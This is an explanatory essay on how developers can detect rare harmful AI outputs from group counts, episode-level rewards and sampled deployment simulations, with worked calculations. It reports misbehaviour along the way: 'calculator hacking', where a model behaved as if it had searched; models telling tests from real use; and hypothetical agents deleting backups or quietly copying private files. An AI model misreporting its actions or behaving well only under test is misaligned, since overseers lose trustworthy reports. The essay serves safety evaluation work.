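The proof that k/b is *sufficient* also requires groups of at least about 80/b items. Two rules that each flag a different 1 in 10,000 outputs disagree on 2 in 10,000, so the groups would need about 400,000 outputs each. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example assistant's groups of 100.

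### What rarity changes

A direct calculation can cover that case. Suppose all the harm comes from one kind of output, such as wrong drug doses, which makes up a fraction e of the total. A rival rule blames a different and equally common kind, such as answers about tax deadlines. If the counts are exact, a group rules out the rival whenever it contains different numbers of the two kinds. The number of each kind in a random group approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean ke, so the probability of this is

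1 − exp(−2ke) I₀(2ke)

where I₀ is a modified Bessel function. When ke is small, the probability is close to 2ke. The table uses e = 1 in 10,000.

| Group size | Groups with either kind that contain both | Chance that a group rules out the rival | Average outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2% | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 17% | 5,800 |
| 10,000 | 46% | 69% | 14,500 |
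| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 91% | 110,000 |

Learning from groups of 100 takes only about 1.5% more outputs than learning from individual labels. When ke is well below 1, almost every group that contains either kind contains only one of them, so its count is as clear as an individual label. Once ke exceeds 1, many groups contain both kinds. Each group can then rule out the rival only once, however many relevant outputs it holds, so the number of outputs needed starts to grow with the group size.

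A real detector has to choose among many possible rules. Suppose there are a million wrong rules, each flagging a different kind of output that is as common as the harmful kind. Ruling them all out with 99% confidence takes about 930 groups of 100 outputs, and about nine of those 93,000 outputs would be harmful. This assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that no wrong rule overlaps with it. A rule that flags only wrong doses for children, for example, matches the true rule on many outputs and takes longer to rule out.

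### When the counts are wrong

Exact counts are a strong assumption. Suppose graders also count a fraction f of harmless outputs as harmful, at random. A group then contains about kf false alarms, and this number varies by about √(kf). If kf is well below 1, one real harm still stands out. If it is above 1, separating the two rules by three standard deviations takes about

n = 18kf/e

outputs. With one false alarm per 1,000 outputs and a fault in 1 in 10,000, that is 180,000 outputs for groups of 1,000 and 18 million for groups of 100,000.

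In groups of 100, about nine flagged groups in ten would contain only false alarms. A recurring fault would still stand out, as it does with any-harm labels, because wrong doses would land in a flagged group every time and harmless outputs only about one time in ten. (By the same measure, the ordinary variation in the assistant's scores makes a group average as noisy as a count with one false alarm per 64 outputs.)

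Consistent grading errors are worse than random ones. If graders always count blunt refusals as harmful, the detector will learn to flag blunt refusals, and more data will reinforce this error.

*PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) tests a privacy scheme that hides individual labels by adding random noise to each group's average. At a privacy budget of 1, one of the settings tested, the noise is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.4 in the count, which is larger than the change of 1 that a single harmful output makes. Since the noise in the count doesn't grow with group size, about 360,000 outputs would still be enough to tell the two rules apart for groups of up to about 10,000.

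### A detector that never flags anything

The bounds above limit the average error, which is a poor target when harm is rare. A detector that labels every output harmless could still satisfy a guarantee that excess error is at most 1%, or even 0.01%.

To rule that out, b has to be well below the harm rate. If b is a tenth of the harm rate, or 1 in 100,000, groups of 100 require 10 million outputs at the k/b rate, which is one day of the assistant's traffic, and a trillion at the k/b² rate. Individual labels would require 10 billion at the corresponding 1/b² rate, so rarity accounts for much of the difficulty even without groups. These are worst-case figures that omit constants, and a recurring, recognizable fault should require far less data, as in the two-rule calculation.

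The same problem can affect training. Under squared loss, a perfect detector of the assistant's harmful outputs has a loss of 0, and one that never flags anything has a loss of 0.0001. A detector that flags an equally rare but harmless kind of output has a loss of 0.0002, because it raises false alarms and also misses every harmful output. A detector that has started to flag the wrong kind of output can therefore reduce its loss by flagging nothing.

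A model can match the group counts closely and still judge single items poorly. In *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances*, Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2024) prove that, given enough groups, a model's squared error on single items is at most 16k times its squared error on group averages, where k is the group size. They also show that some growth with k is unavoidable. For the assistant, this bound guarantees that a detector beats one that never flags anything only if its squared error on group averages is at most a sixteenth of the other's.

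EasyLLP lets the developer change the loss. If the loss counts a miss 10,000 times as heavily as a false alarm, never flagging anything becomes about as bad as flagging everything. This adds noise, because the 100 harmful outputs in a million then carry as much weight as all the others combined.

### How the groups are formed

The EasyLLP formula is right only if the other outputs in a group are harmful at the overall rate. Suppose the developer groups conversations by topic, and one topic has a harm rate of 1 in 100. Harmless outputs in that topic would get an average label of about 0.98, because their groups contain about one harmful output on average. The detector would learn to flag the whole topic. Using the topic's own harm rate in the formula instead of the overall rate would remove this error.

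Deliberately chosen groups can also help. PriorBoost, the algorithm of Javanmard and colleagues, puts items with similar predicted labels together. It then trains on the group average as if it were each member's own label, without EasyLLP's correction. They prove that doing this with random groups leaves a permanent error in linear models. However much data there is, the squared error in the model's coefficients stays at or above about

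(1 − 1/k)² ‖θ\*‖²

where θ\* is the vector of true coefficients. For groups of 100, this is 98% of the error from setting every coefficient to zero. If the groups contain items with similar expected labels, the error shrinks toward zero as the data grow. The result doesn't show that random groups are useless, because EasyLLP removes the same bias with arithmetic.

The developer doesn't need to know in advance which items are similar. PriorBoost divides the data into parts, puts the first part into random groups and trains a rough model on their average labels. It uses that model to sort the next part by predicted label, cuts the sorted list into groups, gets the average label for each group and trains a better model. In an experiment with about a million artificial data points, 256 rounds and groups of up to 64, the final model was as good as one trained on individual labels. Models trained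 on random groups got worse as the groups grew. A version that kept training on the data from all earlier rounds also did worse, because the early group averages were poor labels.

In the ideal case, this method would put 100 of the assistant's harmful outputs into one group, and a count of 100 out of 100 would identify all of them. But examples of a fault that the rough model doesn't detect would be scattered among groups that look safe, and each would get a label of 0.01. In the experiment with yes-or-no labels, Javanmard and colleagues also rounded each group's average to 0 or 1, which would erase any harm that made up less than half of a group. The rounding did much less damage in their experiment than it would with rare harm, because their artificial labels were about evenly split.

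Some other methods *require* groups with different harm rates. Suppose one large set of outputs has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and another of the same size has a rate of 1 in 100,000. A harmful output drawn at random from the combined sets has a 99% chance of coming from the first set, while a harmless one has about a 50% chance. A classifier trained to guess which set an output came from therefore learns something about harm, and the known harm rates can be used to convert its guesses into predictions of harm. *Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise* (Zhang, Wang and Scott, 2022) builds this conversion into the loss and extends the approach to several classes.

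If the two sets have the same harm rate, a classifier can't learn to detect harm by comparing them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warned in 2023 that many methods of this type would fail on random groups for that reason. The harmless outputs must also be similar in both sets. If one set came from a medical product and the other from a coding tool, the classifier would mostly learn to recognize medical text rather than harm.

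In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that groups are random. They assume only that the labels are independent of each other once the content of the outputs is known. Their method matches the number of positive items in a group, along with the number of positive pairs, triples and so on. Proportion matching is the special case that matches only the number of positive items.

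Counting pairs of harmful outputs could help even when harm is rare. If a group of 100 outputs contains one harmful output, a detector can match the count by giving each output a 1% chance of being harmful. That implies an expected 0.99 ordered pairs of harmful outputs, but the true number is zero. A detector that assigns all the probability to one output correctly predicts zero pairs, though it might still pick the wrong output. Ma and colleagues prove that adding higher-order matches, such as pair counts, can only narrow the set of best solutions, and that the correct classifier stays in that set if it was among the candidates.

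They use these matches because calculating the exact probability of a set of counts is too slow with many classes. They cite a running time of about k^(q−1) log k per group, where q is the number of classes. With only two classes, harmful and harmless, this is k log k, so a developer could probably use the exact probability.

### Experiments on unbalanced data

Most experiments in this field use fairly balanced data. In 2025, Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested their method on tasks such as telling odd digits from even ones and animals from machines, with groups of up to 512. It was the most accurate method at every group size, with the largest lead for large groups and short training runs. The 2023 tests of EasyLLP included tasks where about 10% of the images were positive, such as recognizing one digit out of ten. But they measured accuracy, and a classifier that labeled every image negative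 would have scored about 90% on those tasks.

Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) looked at rarer classes in *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained image classifiers on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. The classifier labels some of the unlabeled images and learns from those labels, so it tends to overlook rare classes more and more. To counter this, they penalized the classifier when its predictions departed from the overall class proportions. In the most unbalanced setting, where the rarest class made up about 0.4% of images, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.1% to 72.8% with one standard method and from 75.5% to 77.1% with another. The classifier also found clearly more of the rarest class during training, without doing much worse on the most common one.

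That class was still about 40 times as common as the assistant's harmful outputs. The method also used one estimate of the overall proportions instead of a separate count for each group. It depended on individual labels too, with at least nine labeled images of the rarest class. Akiba and colleagues left out settings with fewer than nine because every method failed in them.

A developer may well have a few individual labels, for instance from red-team tests, along with counts from real use. Some inputs would be more common in one source than in the other. Singh and colleagues study this situation, assuming that the same input has the same chance of a positive label in both sources. Their training method combines the errors on individual labels and group averages with a term that uses both kinds of label to align the two sources. On several public data sets, it predicted single items better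 than methods that used only the group averages or ignored them. Their work concerns numerical predictions for uses such as advertising, and none of these studies tested whether such a combination can find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

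## Can one reward for a whole episode expose one bad step?

The corrections for group counts rely on random groups. The steps of a single task depend on each other, so they need separate results.

Suppose the example assistant now works as an agent on tasks of 100 steps. In 1 task in 10,000, it takes one harmful step, such as deleting a customer's only backup. Each run through a task is an episode. Under outcome supervision, the developer gives one reward at the end of the episode. Under process supervision, every step gets its own reward. Process supervision shows directly where the agent went wrong, but someone has to judge 100 steps instead of one result. (The agent is hypothetical, and the calculations about it are illustrations.)

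The results below assume that the final reward reflects the harm. They don't apply if an agent that destroys the backup still earns a reward of 1 for solving the customer's problem.

### When the final reward is a sum

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) has the most favorable result for coarse feedback. They assume that each step has its own hidden reward and that the final reward is the sum of these. The developer has a record of every step in every episode, plus each episode's total reward.

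Someone with a large pile of receipts that list the items bought but give only the total paid could work out the price of each item in a similar way. The method looks for step rewards whose sums match the totals:

r̂ = the r that minimizes Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

Here H is the number of steps, s is the agent's state, a is the action it takes in that state, R is the episode's total reward, and the outer sum runs over episodes. The developer fits r̂ on half of the episodes and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half. Any algorithm designed for process supervision can then learn from the second half.

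The fit can match an episode's total reward while overrating the early steps and underrating the later ones by the same amount. The proof addresses this with the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. When many episodes pass through the same state, the steps before it are independent of the steps after it, given that state, so errors in the two parts can't keep offsetting each other. If the total error is small across these episodes, the error in each part must be nearly constant. The total error will therefore also be small for a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) that mostly visits such states.

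For totals between 0 and 1, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) √(C(π) log(M/δ) / n)

J(π) is the true average reward of a policy π, Ĵ(π) is the average that the fitted rewards predict, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and n is the number of episodes. C(π) measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of states and actions, of how often π reaches that state and takes that action to how often the policy that generated the data does so.

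The bound does not grow exponentially with the episode length H. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H. Those factors can still be large, since H³ is a million for an episode of 100 steps.

### A harmful step that the data hardly contain

Suppose the data come from the current agent, which deletes the backup in 1 episode in 10,000. The developer uses the fitted rewards to judge a new version that deletes it in 1 episode in 100. C is then at least 100, so the bound requires 100 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. If the new version always deletes the backup, C is at least 10,000. If the current agent never deletes it, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

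The bound is also weak for the current agent, where C is 1, because it limits the error in an average, and deletions lower the agent's average reward by at most 0.0001. Guaranteeing an error that small would take about 10^14 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

That figure is a worst case. As with group counts, a fault can be far easier to find if it recurs in a recognizable form. A million episodes would contain about 100 deletions. If each deletion lowers the total by 0.5, and the fit predicts the rest of the total to within about 0.1, then averaging over the 100 cases gives the effect of a deletion to within about 0.01. So a single total per episode can expose a rare bad step if the step recurs, the total reflects it, and the reward model treats the cases as alike.

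A developer can also train an agent to avoid a harmful step without learning that the step is harmful. Jia and colleagues' basic method needs good coverage of every policy that training might produce, since an error in r̂ could make an untested action look attractive. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low rewards where the data leave room for doubt. This steers the agent away from poorly covered actions, so the data need to cover only a good policy. If safe ways of finishing the task are common in the data, this training gives the agent no incentive to start deleting backups. However, it would equally discourage a rare but useful action, and it doesn't give the developer a list of harmful steps.

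Coverage is also harder to achieve with language models. When each action adds one token and the state is all the text so far, the final state contains the whole episode. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single steps then essentially means covering whole episodes, which is a much stronger requirement. If a new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 steps in an episode, it is about 14,000 times as likely to produce that episode. The result is more useful when a state can be summarized, for instance as the current contents of a database. Coverage may also be better than these ratios suggest if the reward model treats similar states alike.

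### The price of a single total

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much the missing step rewards cost. They let each step earn between 0 and 1, so that the total can be as high as H. With good coverage, finding a policy whose average total is within ε of the best takes about

H⁴/ε²

episodes. Their pessimistic algorithm achieves this rate, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The known lower bound for process supervision is H³/ε², so replacing the step rewards with one total costs an extra factor of H.

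For the example agent, that factor is 100. Rarity has a much larger effect. Allowing an average loss of one full step's reward per episode means ε = 1, while ruling out a loss of that size in 1 episode in 10,000 means ε = 0.0001. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.0001 multiplies both bounds by 100 million.

In the worst case behind these figures, every step offers two actions, one slightly better than the other, and the data contain both equally often, which is quite different from a rare disaster. The label is also very noisy, because it is always either 0 or H and only its average equals the true total. If the labels gave the exact total, a little over 100 episodes would usually be enough to solve for the 100 unknown differences. Noise in the final reward therefore accounts for many of the episodes needed, and a developer may be able to reduce that noise with a better grader.

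Ren and Xie also show that comparisons can replace numerical totals. If people say which of two episodes they prefer, as in RLHF, the number of episodes needed grows with H at the same leading rate, apart from factors that depend on how preferences relate to rewards. Those factors can be large. According to Jia and colleagues, they inevitably grow exponentially with the range of the rewards in the standard model of preferences.

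### When one failure spoils the episode

An episode with 99 safe steps and one disaster isn't 99% safe. A developer may therefore prefer a final reward that is 1 if every step was safe and 0 otherwise. This is the any-harm label with "yes" and "no" swapped. Mathematically, it multiplies the step rewards instead of adding them:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_H

where each r is 1 for a safe step and 0 for a harmful one. Ren and Xie call this an all-success reward, and they prove that any learning algorithm may need on the order of 2^H episodes to do well.

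The example in their proof works like a combination lock. Every step has two possible actions, of which one is correct, and the episode succeeds only if all H actions are correct. The policy that produced the data chooses at random, so an episode succeeds with probability 2^(−H). With 20 steps, that is about one in a million. Each failure rules out only one of the million combinations, so until a success turns up the algorithm can do little but guess. The expected shortfall from a perfect policy is at least

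¼ (1 − n × 2^(1−H))

Getting it below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) episodes, which is about 260,000 for 20 steps and 3 × 10^29 for 100. Single steps are covered very well in this example, since each correct action appears in half of the episodes and C is only 2. That coverage would have been enough if the episode's reward were a sum of step rewards.

The lock is nearly the opposite of a model that is usually good, because almost all of its episodes fail and any step could be responsible. Almost all of the example agent's episodes succeed, and if the labels are accurate, a single success shows that none of the steps in that episode was bad.

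As with an any-harm label, a step affects the reward only if every other step is safe. The table shows how often that happens in an episode of 100 steps, assuming steps fail independently.

| Chance that a step is safe | Chance that the other 99 are all safe | Times a harmful step must occur, on average, for one clear case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the lock) | 1.6 × 10^(−30) | 6 × 10^29 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 160 |
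| 99% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1.01 |
| 99.9999% (the example agent) | 99.99% | 1.0001 |

When an episode contains at most one harmful step, the all-success reward equals 1 minus the number of harmful steps. This is a sum, so the more favorable results for sums apply almost unchanged to a usually safe agent. The exponential lower bound is therefore not evidence that all-success rewards are useless for removing rare harm. The bound matters more for an agent that is still bad at its task, or for long tasks where a few percent of steps go wrong.

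Ren and Xie give conditions under which all-success rewards are learnable, and they use two measures of difficulty. The first is how much an algorithm loses when it passes information back from later steps to earlier ones. It is at most 1/v², where v is the lowest chance that all the remaining steps succeed, across every state and policy the algorithm considers. If v is 0.99, this bound is about 1.02, but a single dead end, where success is impossible, makes v zero and can make the measure infinite. The second is how hard it is to distinguish between different sets of step rewards using only the final reward. It becomes infinite if, for example, two suspect steps always occur together.

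The example agent produces few failures to learn from. A million episodes would include about 100 failed ones, with 10,000 steps in total. The algorithm can rule out steps that also appear in successful episodes, but a language model rarely repeats a step word for word, so the algorithm has to decide which steps are alike. For example, deleting a file is harmless in most tasks. If the reward model doesn't distinguish those deletions from deleting the only backup, the successful episodes will make the harmful step look safe.

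A numerical total can hide a disaster even more completely. Ren and Xie describe a reward that stops accumulating after the first step that earns zero or less. An agent that earns 1, 1 and then −1 for a catastrophic third step gets a total of 1, the same as an agent that makes steady progress and earns 0.1 at each of ten steps. Step rewards would distinguish the two episodes.

### How evidence about a step fades

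In the results for sums, an early step adds its reward to the total as directly as a late one. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), which covers factory inspection as well as AI reasoning, studies a final reward that depends only on the final state. An early mistake then affects the reward only through its effect on that state, and each later step can make that effect harder to detect.

Let Δ² measure how much the state just after step t differs, on average, depending on whether that step was sound or faulty. (Formally, it is the χ²-divergence between the two distributions of states.) Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of this difference, so at most

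η^(H−t) Δ²

of it reaches the outcome. Suppose, for example, that every step has a 5% chance of repairing a faulty state and a 5% chance of spoiling a sound one. Then η is 0.81, and after 20 more steps only about 1.5% of the difference is left.

Telling a sound step from a faulty one takes at least about 1/(η^(H−t) Δ²) outcomes. With n outcomes, a developer can therefore judge only steps within a certain distance of the end, which Emadi calls the critical horizon:

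H_crit ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 steps if η is 0.7. Even doubling the number of outcomes extends the horizon by fewer than seven steps at η = 0.9.

This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem. Emadi points out that the theorem assumes bounded coverage, whereas the coverage ratio in Emadi's processes grows exponentially with length.

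Whether the evidence of a harmful step fades depends on which effects of the harm remain at the end of the episode. If no later step can undo the harm and the final grader always notices it, then η is the chance that a step is safe. For the example agent, 100 steps would barely weaken the evidence. Evidence of mistakes that later steps can repair fades faster, but a repaired mistake has often done less damage. The worst case for the developer is harm that doesn't show in the final state. For example, an agent that copies private files to an outsider and then finishes its task may leave the customer's system looking exactly as it should. A grader who inspects only the final state will miss this however many episodes there are, but one who reads the whole record could catch it.

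Emadi's experiments support the formula but don't involve rare harm. In artificial processes with ten states, the measured evidence faded at the predicted rate. With 1,000 samples, the accuracy of tracing outcomes to steps fell to chance at or before the predicted horizon. Of 50 solutions a language model wrote to grade-school math problems, 16% had at least 80% of their steps right but reached a wrong answer. Those solutions would have scored highly under a reward for the number of correct steps.

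Emadi recommends checkpoints, which fall between outcome and process supervision. A check partway through an episode leaves fewer steps between the earlier steps and the feedback on them. If evidence fades at the same rate throughout, evenly spaced checks are best for judging the hardest step. If the rate varies, the checks should be closer together where evidence fades faster. For a process with 50 stages, η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 outcomes, the horizon is about 47 stages, so one check in the middle is enough. The example agent's developer could review each task after every ten steps, which takes ten reviews per task. An unfavorable review would then leave ten suspect steps instead of 100.

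If the developer can restart a task from any point, reruns can also produce step rewards. The developer takes the average final result of reruns from just after a step and subtracts the average from just before it. The difference is called the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that training an agent to maximize the advantages measured for any fixed policy leads to the same best behavior as training it on the true rewards. Rewarding each step with the average result after it, without subtracting the average before it, can lead to a worse policy.

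Suppose episodes succeed 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time after a certain bad step. A hundred reruns from just before that step and a hundred from just after it would show the difference clearly. Checking every step of a 100-step episode this way would take about 10,000 reruns, which would have to run in a sandbox so that the harmful step does no real damage.

Emadi warns that reruns have diminishing returns. If their results have a correlation of ρ, any number of reruns gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent ones. On the math problems the correlation was about 0.49, so even many reruns gave only about as much information as two independent ones. This matters less when the developer wants to judge one particular step, because reruns from a fixed point with fresh randomness are independent of each other. It matters more when the developer wants to learn about a kind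 of step that appears in many tasks, because rerunning one task doesn't show how that kind of step turns out in others.

### Scoring sentences from a label for the whole response

FRACTAL, a method by Makhija and colleagues, applies these ideas to real text by treating a response as a group of sentences. The model predicts a label for each sentence, then takes the best, worst or average of them as its prediction for the whole response, depending on which one determines the response's label in that task. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the response's actual label.

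Makhija and colleagues found that matching the response labels wasn't enough for strong performance, so they added two kinds of prior information. One is a rough guess about each sentence, such as its similarity to the source document. The other is a guess about whether two sentences should have the same label. The training loss is a weighted average of the mismatch with the response labels and the mismatches with these guesses.

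FRACTAL then uses the model's predictions to label sentences for a final round of training. When a response is only as good as its worst sentence, every sentence in a good response gets a good label. In a bad response, each sentence gets the label the model scores as more likely, but if that would make them all good, FRACTAL labels the lowest-scoring sentence bad. The method can also learn from comparisons between responses. In one example, people preferred another answer over a three-sentence response about a pirate in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and FRACTAL marked the last two sentences of the rejected response as inaccurate.

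Makhija and colleagues tested FRACTAL in nearly 2,000 experiments on six datasets, covering retrieval, question answering, summarization and mathematical reasoning. They report that it reached up to 93% of the performance of a model trained on sentence labels, with about a tenth as many labels. When they used its scores for individual steps as rewards in RLHF on a math task, performance improved by 5 percentage points. So recovering finer feedback from coarse labels can improve a language model's performance as well as help locate mistakes.

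These tasks concern relevance and accuracy, and good overall performance on them doesn't show that FRACTAL could find a kind of bad sentence that appears in 1 response in 10,000. The rule for bad responses would help there, because it always marks at least one sentence. But as with max pooling, the model might pick the wrong sentence, and the final round would then reinforce the mistake. The prior information could also mislead the model, because a sentence that gives a dangerous dose of a drug can be as similar to the source document as one that gives the correct dose.

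## How rare can a failure be before sampling misses it?

Developers can learn from group counts, any-harm labels or final rewards only if the failure appears in their data at least a few times. If a developer checks a large sample of outputs and finds no failures, how common could the failure still be?

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a fraction p of a model's outputs are harmful, and the outputs are independent. The chance that a sample of n outputs contains no harmful one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

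n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the harm rate were 3/n or higher, a sample of n outputs would contain no harmful ones at most 5% of the time, so a clean sample rules out such rates with 95% confidence. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires the 30,000 clean outputs mentioned earlier, and ruling out 1 in 200,000 requires 600,000.

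These samples are small next to the traffic of a popular model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* puts the use of language models at billions of queries a day. The table shows how many harmful outputs a day a clean sample still leaves possible, for the example assistant and for a service with a hundred times its traffic. (The calculations about the assistant are again illustrations.)

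| Clean outputs checked | Harm rate ruled out | Harmful outputs a day at that rate, out of 10 million | Out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1 |

To show that a failure happens less than once a day on average, the developer needs to check a sample three times as large as a day's traffic and find no failures.

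The detection floor is the harm rate below which a sample will probably contain no failures. For a sample of a million outputs, the floor is about 1 in 1.4 million, the rate at which the sample has a 50% chance of containing no failures. But finding no failures in that sample rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 333,000. A failure that occurs once in 500,000 outputs, for example, has a 14% chance of not appearing in the sample.

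Accurate labels of whether each group contains any harmful output give the same bound, since 300 clean groups of 100 contain 30,000 clean outputs. But if the reviewer catches only half of the harmful outputs, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The outputs also have to be independent. If 30,000 outputs come from 300 users, and the failure affects all of a user's conversations or none of them, the developer has in effect checked 300 cases. The bound is then 1 in 100 users rather than 1 in 10,000 outputs.

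### Replaying real conversations

The rule of three applies only to inputs like the ones in the sample, and test prompts often differ from what users ask. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that starts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues draw conversations at random from an earlier model's traffic, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An AI grader then checks the responses for known kinds of misbehavior. The share of responses flagged for each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.

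The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The GPT-5.4 conversations served mainly to check the forecasts against what happened after release.

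The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4 and registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be about 7 or 15. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

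Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how web tools behaved. The team checked this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. They estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts taken from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, both these prompts and Deployment Simulation applied and the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For example, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Neither model produced such content on the difficult prompts, whereas the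 simulation predicted an increase.

Assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same was a harder baseline to beat. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their simulation would be more accurate than this baseline, but the results for GPT-5.4 didn't support this. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories but less accurate on average. It did better when rates changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories where this happened.

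The method can also reveal kinds of misbehavior that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. However, they ran this test in hindsight, and calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would detect something rare.

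### Where the floor lies

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 responses would contain one on average, and 37% of the time it would contain none. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still be hard to estimate, because the same sample would contain only about two cases and chance could easily halve or double that number.

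The floor for noticing a *new* kind of failure is higher, because an auditor may overlook a pattern that appears only once. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit finds any new type that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They allow for up to ten new types and want at most a 5% chance of missing any that is common enough to matter. For each type, the harm rate θ therefore has to be high enough that

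P(fewer than 10 cases among N responses) ≤ 0.05/10

This requires an expected count of about 20. With N = 700,000, θ is about 1 in 35,000. If a single case were enough and there were only one type to find, the formula would reduce to the rule of three, and the floor would be about 1 in 233,000. Having to recognize a pattern raises the floor nearly sevenfold. At 1 in 35,000, the example assistant would produce about 290 harmful outputs a day.

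A sample must be about ten times larger to have the same chance of catching a failure that is ten times rarer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

One proposal is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the imbalance. Suppose a failure can occur only in medical conversations, which make up 1% of traffic. If 30,000 medical conversations contain no failures, the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000 among them and below 1 in a million overall. With random sampling, the developer would need 3 million conversations to establish the same overall bound. But the smaller sample is enough only if the developer knows where the failure can occur, and a developer who is wrong about that gets a false bound.

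Williams and colleagues also excluded from their sample business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the coding agent and from other companies' software. A failure triggered by attached files could therefore be common but never appear in the sample. They found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so a bound for last month's traffic may not hold next month.

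To test how well outside researchers could forecast without OpenAI's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, which is only a little better than chance. A sample of 100,000 responses with no failures would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 33,000.

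A model is also less likely to recognize real conversations as a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests from a set of transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of traditional tests as tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore have more trouble hiding its bad behavior in a simulation than in a traditional test.

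Simulating an agent also requires a safe substitute for the systems it acts on, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using the original transcript and a copy of the code. A judge model then did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

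### Forecasting beyond the sample

A query that the model answered safely in a test can still carry some risk, because the model might answer differently next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly drawn response to it shows the unwanted behavior. Each query then gets a probability instead of a yes-or-no result, and the largest probabilities in the sample help predict those of still riskier queries outside it.

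Small probabilities of a harmful answer are common. *Estimating Tail Risks* tested several models on 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when limited to its most likely response. After 10,000 random responses per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

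If a model receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n and answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

Jones and colleagues use the term "aggregate risk" for the probability that at least one of many queries produces a harmful output. It can be high even if the probability for each query is low. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the aggregate risk is 63%.

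To forecast it, they need to know how high the elicitation probabilities go in a larger set of queries. They convert each probability p to a score

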